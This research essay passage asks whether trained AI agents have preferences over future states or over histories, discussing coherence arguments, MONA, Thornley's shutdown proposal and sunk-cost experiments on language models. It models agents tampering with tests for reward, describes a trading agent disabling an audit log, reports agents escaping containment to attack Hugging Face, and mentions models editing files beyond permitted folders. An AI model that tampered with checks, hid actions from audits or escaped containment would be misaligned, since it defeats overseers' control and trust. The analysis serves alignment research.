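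The inference works equally well if the agent cares about several future dates, or a sum over the whole future, instead of one particular moment. It starts to fail when preferences about immediate actions outweigh preferences about their consequences, though even then it may hold part of the time. For example, a commuter who refuses on principle to take taxis can still plan like a maximiser when choosing between the bus and the bike.

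Byrnes expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he thinks Yudkowsky has tended to assume this in his writings without arguing for it, and that since nobody has proved it, safer designs may still be possible.

### Training that grades results

In a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky describes a money pump in which an agent pays a penny for each of three fruit swaps and ends up with the fruit it started with. Under Shah's construction, the agent might simply prefer histories that contain such circles. Yudkowsky answers that reinforcement learning would "crush out" a preference like that in almost any environment that grades later outcomes. He thinks natural selection has done the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

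Suppose a program starts each training run with ten coins, and its score is the number of coins it has at the end. If it goes once round the circle of paid swaps, it scores 7, and if it makes no swaps, it scores 10. Training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common, so the circling dies out, whatever the program's reason for it. This depends on what the score measures, though. If the swaps were free, both behaviours would score 10 and training would not favour either.

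Shah doesn't deny that training could have this effect, and he thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents. Byrnes calls Yudkowsky's argument reasonable, but says it includes a prediction about what developers will do, which no theorem about preferences contains. Another participant replied that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a broad class of arguments that includes this one, so that part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

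The prediction about developers is already coming true. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program attempts a task whose result a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The program is rewarded if its result passes, whatever method it used. Byrnes accepts that training this way on long tasks selects for agents that are good at steering towards outcomes.

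The longer a task is, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of going as expected, a program that follows a fixed list of steps will finish a 20-step task about 36 per cent of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6 per cent of the time. To do better, it has to detect what went wrong and find another way to the same result. Some researchers conclude that the more an AI's success depends on revising long plans, the more it will act as if it wants things.

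This is a good reason to expect trained agents to pursue results within a task, but a weaker reason to expect them to care about the world after the task ends, or to care only about results. A driver who finds the road closed, for example, looks for another route but can still obey the speed limit.

### Grace's force

Grace argues that the demand for coherence can change an agent's behaviour even though no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent. It only has to make some behaviours more likely than others. She describes three ways this could happen:

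- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and changes them.
- Its makers, or a selection process that rewards success, make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents do better in competition with incoherent ones.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a dollar off in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the start and still can't go to morning classes. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants good memberships and low prices, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

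Grace expects such a program to end up much as it began, but with less internal conflict. If it treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is unlikely to start to strongly prefer some particular sequence of purchases. It will also waste less. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that has three chief executives in turn, each of whom has different ideas and undoes the last one's work. An agent that stops working against itself has more effect on the world, so she thinks coherence usually makes agents more goal-directed.

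But this pressure doesn't favour states over histories. Grace notes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent, so nothing inside it pushes it to change. The same is true of the family that wants both fish and pasta every day, and of an agent that wants to win without lying. If agents end up much as they began, an agent that begins with a consistent preference about its own conduct should keep it. Grace's conclusion therefore also depends on her guess that AI systems will start out wanting ordinary things like money, points and clicks.

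Pressure from the makers could push a program toward goals about future states or away from them. If the owner won't pay more than 13 dollars for a red ball and her program pays 15 because it is Tuesday, she has a reason to correct it. If she objects to deceit, she has the same kind of reason to correct a program that gets her the ball for 10 dollars by deceiving the seller.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's example. She also says it isn't clear that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. AI Impacts is similarly cautious, claiming that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, if the system is already at least slightly goal-directed. One critic objected that we can identify a creature's "real" preferences only from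 its behaviour, which brings back Shah's problem.

### The pupils who wanted funny prices

Byrnes illustrates why the premise matters with a pretend stock market in a school. None of the pupils cares about ending up with a lot of play money, but they all enjoy making the prices show funny numbers, such as 69 or 666. The market is full of easy profits that nobody takes, and every pupil is content.

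Another participant replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that players with coherent strategies would then make most of the trades. On this view, chance differences between players are enough for a market to create pressure towards coherence, even if nobody in it wants to be coherent.

Suppose a share pays 50 at the end of each week, and one pupil spends all her money every week buying shares at 69. She loses about 28 per cent each time and has 4 per cent left after ten weeks, while the pupils who sell to her get richer. So the reply is right about her if money carries over from week to week. If the teacher tops up every account each Monday, she can keep overpaying indefinitely.

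The reply doesn't show that the survivors care about money. While the share is worth 50, a pupil who trades at 50 because it is their favourite number does as well as one who is trying to get rich. The difference appears only when conditions change. If the share starts paying 60, the pupil who loves 50 will still sell it for 50, while the one who wants money will adjust. Varied conditions therefore favour agents that pursue the graded result over agents whose tastes happened to coincide with it. Such conditions don't eliminate a pupil who wants money but refuses to lie, unless lying is profitable.

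Byrnes answered that the main dispute about AI is whether the agent cares almost exclusively about outcomes, so nobody can assume that it does.

### Would rules survive reflection?

According to another argument for the premise, training may produce an agent with mixed preferences, but its preferences about outcomes will eventually dominate. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want the same, whereas an AI that objects only to committing murders of its own has no such reason to pass the objection on, because a successor's murder would not be its own. Similarly, someone who hates touching insects may be happy to pay another person to remove them, or to lose the disgust altogether.

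An agent can also have a reason to remove its own rules. Suppose it uses one utility function at work and another at home. While at work, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never switches.

Byrnes replied that some preferences aren't about the distant future and don't mention the agent either, such as wanting a person to keep power continuously. An AI that only wants her to have power eventually might lock her up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it to her later. That plan wouldn't satisfy an AI that wants her to keep power throughout, and such an AI would have good reason to build successors with the same preference.

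This answers the point about successors well, but the preference doesn't have to be about conduct. A penalty for every year in which she lacks power is an ordinary reward on states. An agent with that penalty might still lock her up for one year to prevent her from losing power for five. To rule that out, the agent has to treat any lapse as a complete failure, like the writer who wanted a reader every year.

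Byrnes's other reply is that people's ideas of good conduct often cover what they cause as well as what they do. Someone who builds a robot to kill a friend hasn't been a good friend, even though the robot did the killing. Byrnes isn't sure this notion of responsibility would survive close philosophical examination by a very intelligent agent.

### What grading results leaves open

Training can act only on what a program does, and many different preferences lead to the same actions. A program that wants its code to pass the tests may receive the same rewards as one that wants to program well. If a preference about conduct doesn't lower a program's rewards during training, rewarding results doesn't select against it.

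A preference about conduct can survive even if it reduces performance, provided developers want it. For example, a firm that has trained a trading program for profit alone can train a second program to copy the first whenever the first's next trade would be legal, and otherwise to do nothing. This applies Shah's construction, since the second program is rewarded for matching a rule. The firm gives up only the profits from illegal trades, though it needs another training run. The method doesn't help if the first program is too dangerous to train.

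Developers also have commercial reasons to limit what their programs will do, because customers don't want an assistant that oversteps and deletes their files. Chess programs play far better than any person while considering only legal moves, so they never try to distract an opponent. It is less certain that such narrow limits can work for a general assistant, because the rules of its job are much harder to list. Grading conduct is also slower than grading results. A firm knows its profit at the end of every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. And a company that believes it is in a race may decide that restraint would slow it down too much.

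Evolution provides some evidence that selecting for a result doesn't produce a creature that wants that result. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* points out that play, friendship and love seem to have helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet people and other mammals seem to value them for their own sake. This is weaker evidence on whether selection produces goals about future states or about whole histories, because someone who loves her children cares deeply about their future. Friendship is a better example, since most people want a friend who is loyal to them and would not be satisfied with one who merely produced the same benefits.

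### Did Yudkowsky mean future states?

Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 2* at first said that Yudkowsky and others seem to expect superintelligent AI to care only about future states, at least as a strong default. In the discussion that followed, one reader called this a straw man and argued that Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions usually makes clear what each character cares about. The hospital administrator in that essay, for example, cares only about the number of lives saved, and Yudkowsky allows that someone may prefer some apples to others. He even writes that there is nothing mathematically improper about valuing the feeling of certainty while making a decision, though he doubts that this feeling should matter much when lives are at stake.

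Byrnes replied that the same essay describes an AI "visibly to us humans shooting itself in the foot". No observer could see that without assuming something about what the AI wants. Byrnes argued that either Yudkowsky was assuming, without saying so, that the AI has preferences about the future, or the passage is a mistake.

Another reader said that Yudkowsky's utility functions apply to the whole history of the world, and cited Yudkowsky's views on a puzzle about a stranded hitchhiker. The hitchhiker gets a lift only if the driver predicts that he will pay afterwards. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing in the future, but under Yudkowsky's decision theory he should still pay. Byrnes thought this irrelevant, because a decision theory covers how agents should pursue their desires, not which desires they should have.

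Byrnes added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky, and stopped making the claim. The examples support the readers' interpretation of Yudkowsky. But that interpretation makes the premise harder to defend by coherence alone, because a utility function over the whole course of the world can fit any deterministic policy. Something else then has to rule out strange preferences, and in his 2026 comment Yudkowsky says that training does. The reader who mentioned the hitchhiker relies partly on simplicity, arguing that a utility function with safe conduct built in would be complicated, so training would be unlikely to produce it. That reader also complained that Byrnes had never written down such a function, which Byrnes admitted.

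### When cheating pays

Suppose a programming agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its code passes the tests. Honest work passes 60 per cent of the time, and tampering with the tests always passes. At first the agent tampers in 1 per cent of its attempts. If each round of training multiplies the odds of tampering by the ratio of the average rewards, 1/0.6, the agent will tamper in half of its attempts after nine rounds and in 99 per cent after eighteen.

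Checking can reverse this. If a reviewer catches tampering with probability c and gives a reward of 0 whenever it is caught, tampering earns 1 − c on average, so training favours honest work when c is above 0.4. On harder tasks, where honest work succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to catch more than 80 per cent of the tampering. Results-based training therefore puts the most pressure on a rule when the task is hard and the checking is poor.

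In this model, training can't reinforce tampering if the agent never tampers, so a rule that the agent always follows can last indefinitely. A rule that it follows only 99 per cent of the time disappears. Real neural networks fit the model less neatly, because what they learn on one task can change what they do on another.

The training method MONA is designed to remove the reward for cheating that takes several steps. Suppose a trading program can switch off an audit log and then make an illegal profit of 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning credits switching off the log with 9. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating. Switching off the log earns nothing immediately, and the overseer will presumably rate it badly. Collecting price data earns nothing immediately either, but an overseer who expects it to be useful can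 rate it well.

In effect, MONA sets the discount factor to 0 and adds a reward for conduct, so that any long-term planning comes from the overseer's judgement. The drawback is that the program gets no credit for good ideas the overseer doesn't understand. The method also offers less protection against a fraud that pays off in a single step, which it discourages only if the overseer's rating outweighs the profit.

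Yudkowsky supports his argument with a real case in which AI agents hacked their way out of the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do that.

The attack is evidence against the idea that such agents just twitch, since it took sustained effort towards a result. It doesn't show what the agents valued. They may have wanted a high score, or training may have given them a habit of getting round any obstacle. It also doesn't show that grading results caused the behaviour, because a single incident offers no comparison with similar agents whose training graded conduct instead.

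Cheating also makes it harder to measure what AI can do. For example, a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Estimates of the time horizon can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating.

Suppose a model completes 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20 per cent and fails the rest. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time and its horizon is shorter. If the evaluator leaves out the runs with cheating, the model succeeds on half of the remaining runs and its horizon is eight hours. An evaluator that looks only at final results can't choose between these figures, because the choice depends on how the model got the results.

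A model may go beyond what its user has authorised, for instance by editing files outside the folder it was told to work on. It might do so because it gives finishing the task more weight than the limits, but it might also misunderstand the limits or lose track of them during a long task. Telling these explanations apart requires tests that vary how a model reaches a situation and what it is allowed to do there.

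Withholding a model for overstepping its limits doesn't change the model's preferences. To change them, the company has to train the model on conduct too, and its checks have to catch enough violations to make breaking the rules a losing strategy.

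## Are trained agents better described by state-based or history-dependent preferences?

We can test whether the past itself matters to a trained agent by bringing it to the same state along two routes, giving it the same options and information each time, and comparing its choices. If the choices differ systematically, no utility function over states described at that level of detail can explain them. Experiments on language models have come close to this test, but they changed the model's role or prospects along with its past.

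Suppose a program can finish some half-written software in 30 minutes or replace it with an existing library in 20, with equally good results. In some runs the program wrote the unfinished code itself, and in others it took over identical files from another program. A forward-looking program uses the library either way. A program that prefers not to waste its own work might finish the software only if it wrote the first part.

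Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run per route isn't enough. Suppose the program finishes the software in 60 per cent of runs when it wrote the first part and in 50 per cent when it didn't. With 100 runs per route, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs per route, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

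### Why passing or failing can mislead

An agent with a memoryless policy passes the test whatever its preferences, because the route it took cannot affect its decision. An agent with a memory can also pass if it has never learned to store the relevant parts of its history. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes an early attempt to train a language-model agent on tasks that require a running count. Within the training budget, the agent learned the local part of the task but not the count. Such an agent could appear forward-looking even though its trainers rewarded it for keeping track of the past.

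The same paper uses a measure that can reveal an agent's memory from its reward alone. This "finite-memory ceiling" is the best reward a policy can get using only the last m symbols. Suppose an agent sees a long random sequence made up of two symbols and earns 1 for correctly naming one that came before the last four. A policy that uses only the last four can only guess, so it averages ½. An agent that averages 0.9 must remember something older, though its reward doesn't show why it uses that memory.

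An agent may care only about the future and still choose differently after different routes, because it uses its past as evidence about something it can't see. In the invisible-path experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues, two agents back at the start will choose different steps if they have discovered different parts of the path, although both want only to reach the goal. Without an exploration bonus, the network with no memory reached the goal in 6 per cent of episodes, less than half the rate of the networks with memory. To find out whether the past mattered to the agents other than as evidence, an experimenter would have to show both the whole path and see whether their choices still differed.

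Even then, a difference might be an accident of training. A network's memory can carry useless traces of earlier events, and these may affect its choices. The experimenter can estimate this effect by changing something no sensible preference would concern, such as the order in which the program opened two files. If that changes the program's choices as much as whether it wrote the code, there is no reason to think it cares about its own work.

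Language models raise a further problem, because the model's input is the transcript of the conversation so far. Different routes produce different texts, so if the state is the whole text, two routes never lead to the same state and nobody can run the test. If the experimenter deletes the earlier text, the model has no information about which route it took and passes automatically. The experimenter therefore has to leave a record of the route in the text and say beforehand which differences count as part of the state. In the software example, "you wrote this code" and "another program wrote this code" would count as different routes to the same state, while a remark that the code contains errors would count as a difference in the state.

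The transcripts should also be about the same length. If a model follows its instructions less closely after a hundred steps than after ten, its preferences may have changed, or it may have lost track of the instructions. Repeating the instructions just before the choice helps distinguish between these explanations.

### How well does a goal predict an agent?

We can also compare how well each kind of utility function predicts an agent's actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much easier its actions are to predict if we assume it pursues a certain goal.

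In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The method doesn't assume that the mouse is perfect. For each level of success, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level, and then picks the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here, the best prediction is that the mouse walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

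0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

If we don't know the goal, the method searches a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score, so we can use it to compare state-based and history-based descriptions. The café customer who alternates between tea and coffee scores 0 if her utility depends only on today's drink, because the best prediction is 50/50. If her utility may also depend on yesterday's drink, we can predict every drink after the first, and she scores 0.69 a day. A customer who independently picks tea with probability 0.8 each day scores 0.19 a day under either description.

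A set of utility functions always scores at least as high as any of its subsets, so a higher score for history-based utility doesn't by itself show that it describes an agent better. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if utility can be any function of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, as in Shah's construction. They avoid this by using variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of an MDP, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would have little point.

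They tried their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along one edge. Wind pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. The agent's score fell towards zero as it acted at random more often, from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching it no longer took much skill. But a utility function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares still predicted the agent well, since it headed for those squares. The best-fitting utility function can therefore be narrower than the one the agent maximises.

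The agents in CliffWorld chose actions based only on their current state, so the experiment couldn't have detected path dependence. One of the paper's theorems also shows that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the agent scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. A high score for tomorrow therefore doesn't show that the agent values tomorrow for its own sake.

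*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and says that looking for goals inside a network raises the further problem of deciding what counts as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. But we can compare state-based and history-dependent descriptions of an agent without an objective measure of goal-directedness. If we fix both descriptions in advance and one predicts the agent's next hundred choices better, we have learned something about the agent.

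### Agents trained to vary how long they run

Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown requires them to choose at random between lives of different lengths. Ordinary training may not produce such agents, because every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. Thornley therefore suggests hiding part of the state from the agent. The agent plays a series of games, gets less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and can't observe or remember its earlier choices.

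Suppose an agent plays two games and can make each one short or long. Each game is worth 1, except that the second is worth ½ if it is the same length as the first. An agent that always plays long games gets 1 + ½ = 1.5. An agent that tosses a coin before each game to choose its length gets 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 1.75 on average. Alternating would get 2, but the agent can't do this because it has no information about its earlier choice or which game it is playing.

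*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) credits a reward of this kind to Cullen and colleagues and describes training agents in small grids with coins to collect and buttons that make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose each game length with nearly equal probability and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the length they chose. Thornley, who tested the method with several co-authors, also reports that it worked well for simple agents.

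The agents can't remember earlier games, so they would pass a test that varied those games. But no utility function over single games fits the behaviour the method aims for, because the agent's lack of preference between lengths is a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album.

This rules out utility over the states or the history of one game, but not over the whole series. The trainers' reward depends on the lengths of all the games so far, much as the café customer's goal of trying both drinks depends on her whole week. We could therefore describe the agent as having no preference between lengths, as Thornley does, or as maximising a history-dependent reward that it can't keep track of. We could tell these apart by giving a trained agent a record of its past choices. If it then alternated between lengths, the second description would fit better.

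If Thornley's agents also used resolute choice to avoid money pumps, they would fail the same-state test whenever two different plans brought them to the same decision point.

### Do people judge behaviour by its history?

Many agents learn from rewards that a program has fitted to human judgements, so it matters whether those judgements depend on history. Typically, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The standard model adds up the rewards in each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that the person picks the first with probability

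exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For example, if the totals are 3 and 2, the person picks the first clip 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the model fits the recorded choices.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) questions the common assumptions that each reward depends only on the current state and action and that every moment in a clip counts equally. The researchers compared three reward models. The Markov model could use only the current state and action, the LSTM could also use everything earlier in the clip, and the transformer could do that and also give some moments more weight than others. The researchers judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each task, trained agents on the resulting rewards, and scored the agents by the task's own standard. The table shows average scores over eight runs, and its first column of scores is for agents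 trained on the task's own reward.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | Markov model | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The transformer did best on average in all three groups. But the LSTM, which also had a memory, did worse than the Markov model with the robot arm. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with judgements from a program that added up the task's own Markov rewards. The transformer still did well, although these judgements depended on history only through that sum. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the transformer producing rewards that are easier to learn from, which may also explain its advantage in the original experiment.

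*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) used the same human judgements for eight of these tasks, but tuned the Markov model more carefully and trained it on sections of the clips as well as whole ones. The Markov model's average score over the eight tasks rose from 67.6 to 83.7, while the transformer's reported average was 79.2. The Markov model did better than the transformer on five tasks and worse on three. The comparison left out the maze, where the transformer's lead had been largest.

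*Uni-RLHF* (2024) used crowdsourced judgements instead of the researchers' own. On a set of simulated walking and hopping tasks, agents averaged 55.7 with a transformer's rewards and 50.1 with a Markov model's. The gap varied greatly between tasks, with the transformer 51 points ahead on one hopping task and 19 points behind on one walking task, where the Markov model's score varied widely between runs. The average is therefore weak evidence about whether people's judgements depended on history.

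Kim and colleagues got better evidence from a harder task. They used 300 comparisons to teach a hopping robot to do two backflips in each jump, which a robot trained with a Markov reward failed to learn. The robot's position and speed at landing don't show how many times it has turned over, so a person has to remember the jump to judge whether it did two flips. Adding a flip counter to the state would make the reward Markov again. The experiment shows that people can teach a goal that depends on history, but not how often their ordinary judgements depend on it.

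All of these comparisons measure the trained agents' performance, which is only indirect evidence of how people judge. We could test people's judgments directly by showing them clips with identical endings and different beginnings, and asking them to rate only the ending. A history-dependent reward also doesn't guarantee a history-dependent agent. In their benchmark experiments, Kim and colleagues used policies that took only the current state as input, so the agents would have passed the same-state test whatever their rewards depended on.

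### Do language models honour sunk costs?

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a task that psychologists have used to study why people keep investing in failing projects. The model plays an executive at a company with two divisions. In one version, it first invests 10 million dollars in one division, and in the other, a predecessor has already done so. The model then learns whether that division did well or badly and divides another 20 million dollars between the two. The researchers ran 500 trials for each combination of version and outcome.

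People tend to put the most money into a failing division when they chose it themselves. The model instead gave a failing division less when it had made the first investment (an average of 4.65 million) than when the predecessor had (5.18 million). The difference is only 0.53 million out of 20, but the model's answers varied so little that this is about half a standard deviation. After a success, the model gave the division about 14 million in both versions.

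This resembles the same-state test because the two versions differ in who made the first investment, but they also differ in other ways. In one version, the prompt also warned the model that managers were watching it closely and that its job depended on good judgement. In the other, the model was a new hire and nobody held it responsible for the first investment. The model also picked the division itself in one version, while in the other the division was chosen at random. Any of these differences could account for the half-million-dollar change. If the versions had differed only in who made the first investment, the result would be a small case of path dependence, in which the model overcorrects its own mistakes.

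Barkett and colleagues also had the model advise an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division. The model never agreed to the plan in 500 trials. But it agreed in only 5.6 per cent of trials when the division had done well, so the division's failure does not seem to be the only reason the model rejected the plan.

Two later results seem to show strong escalation. In one, two copies of the model put more money into the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials when they discussed the investment as equals, compared with 46.2 per cent when one decided and the other only advised. But the paper's figures for this result are inconsistent. It gives average shares for one division of 0.462 and 0.992 in two groups of almost equal size, which would make the overall average about 0.73, but it reports 0.487.

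In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. He was getting divorced, was paying for a child's education, and owned stock options tied to the division. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of 50 million dollars. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but they had no control group in which the executive lacked this history. The stock options give even a forward-looking executive a selfish reason to support the division, because their value depends on its future performance.

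In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran a more controlled test on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Language models are trained on text about famous psychology experiments, so they may imitate the behavior expected of a subject. Bose therefore varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the task was the textbook version or a similar one with invented content.

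In an experiment on conformity, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named it, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

Sunk costs had no effect in any condition, with about 160 trials in each. In people, they raise the proportion who continue with a project by about 35 percentage points, and samples of this size would easily have shown an effect that large. Bose also cites Pagliaro's study of eight models, which found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all of them. *CogBias* (2026), however, cites Malberg and colleagues (2024) as finding that language models recommend continuing a failing project when the prompt mentions sunk costs, even if the project's expected value is too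 low. Prompt wording may explain part of the disagreement, since Pagliaro found that for most biases, varying the wording caused more uncertainty than chance variation in the answers did.

The lack of a sunk-cost effect fits a forward-looking description, but the model may just have learned the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs, which it can apply to an invented project as easily as to a familiar one. The model also only reads about past spending, which is different from working on a task for hours and then deciding whether to abandon it.

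The role a prompt gives the model can matter too. Bose found that adding one sentence describing the agent as warm and cooperative, or as sceptical and independent, could remove, weaken or reverse an effect. This makes the change of role in Barkett and colleagues' experiment harder to ignore.

### Reference points and earlier numbers

Bose also tested framing, in which the same options are presented as gains or as losses. In the best-known version, a disease threatens a group of people, and the choice is between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving them all. People choose the certain option about 50 percentage points more often when the outcomes are described as lives saved than when they are described as deaths. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect depended on the prompt naming the experiment, and when it did, the effect was stronger with invented content. This could mean that the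 model was reproducing behaviour associated with the experiment's name rather than judging gains and losses from a reference point of its own.

An anchoring experiment tests whether a number that appears early pulls later estimates towards it. The number had no effect when the model knew the facts, but the model's estimates of invented quantities followed it almost completely. Bose notes that this is equally consistent with sensible use of the only available clue. The invisible path presents the same problem, since the earlier number may affect the model's estimates only as information.

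These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and companies have released several generations since. Newer models also spend more of their training on long tasks, in which they build on their own earlier work. They have more chances to learn good or bad habits for handling unfinished work, so we can't assume they would give the same answers.

### Fitting a utility function to separate choices

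Some of the strongest evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from simple choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented many pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, all from early 2025 or before, and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer.

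To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome x a utility that varies at random around a mean μₓ with standard deviation σₓ. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had firmer and more consistent preferences. Among other checks, they looked for cycles in sets of three outcomes, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of these sets would be cyclic, but in the largest models the proportion was below 1 per cent. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

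This is evidence for transitivity, but it doesn't test path dependence, because the model answers each question separately. Suppose a model always finishes what it has begun. If we ask it in a new conversation whether it would rather have some software finished or save ten minutes, it has begun nothing, so it may choose the ten minutes every time. Those answers would fit a utility function perfectly. But if we ask again when it has written half of the software, it will choose to finish.

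A good fit is also no evidence that the model's preferences are over states rather than histories. The researchers prompt the model to choose which state of the world it would prefer, but a written outcome can describe the past as easily as the present. For example, the list could include both "a finished bridge that cost 80" and "a finished bridge that cost 8". A model that ranked such outcomes consistently would have a utility function over histories, and the statistical method would fit it just as well.

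The method also averages out the effect of one piece of irrelevant context, the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the two. That is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how much a model values each outcome, but it hides how often the order decided the answer. The method also records what models say they prefer, which may differ from what they do during a task.

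An experimenter could use the method to test for path dependence by asking the same questions at the end of different transcripts. Each transcript would describe the same present situation and remaining work, but give a different account of how the model got there. The experimenter would fit a separate utility function to the answers from each transcript and compare them. If "the software is finished" ranked higher only after transcripts in which the model had written the first part itself, and reordering trivial events had no such effect, a purely state-based description would fail. The experimenter could then let the model continue the task and check whether it acted as its answers implied.
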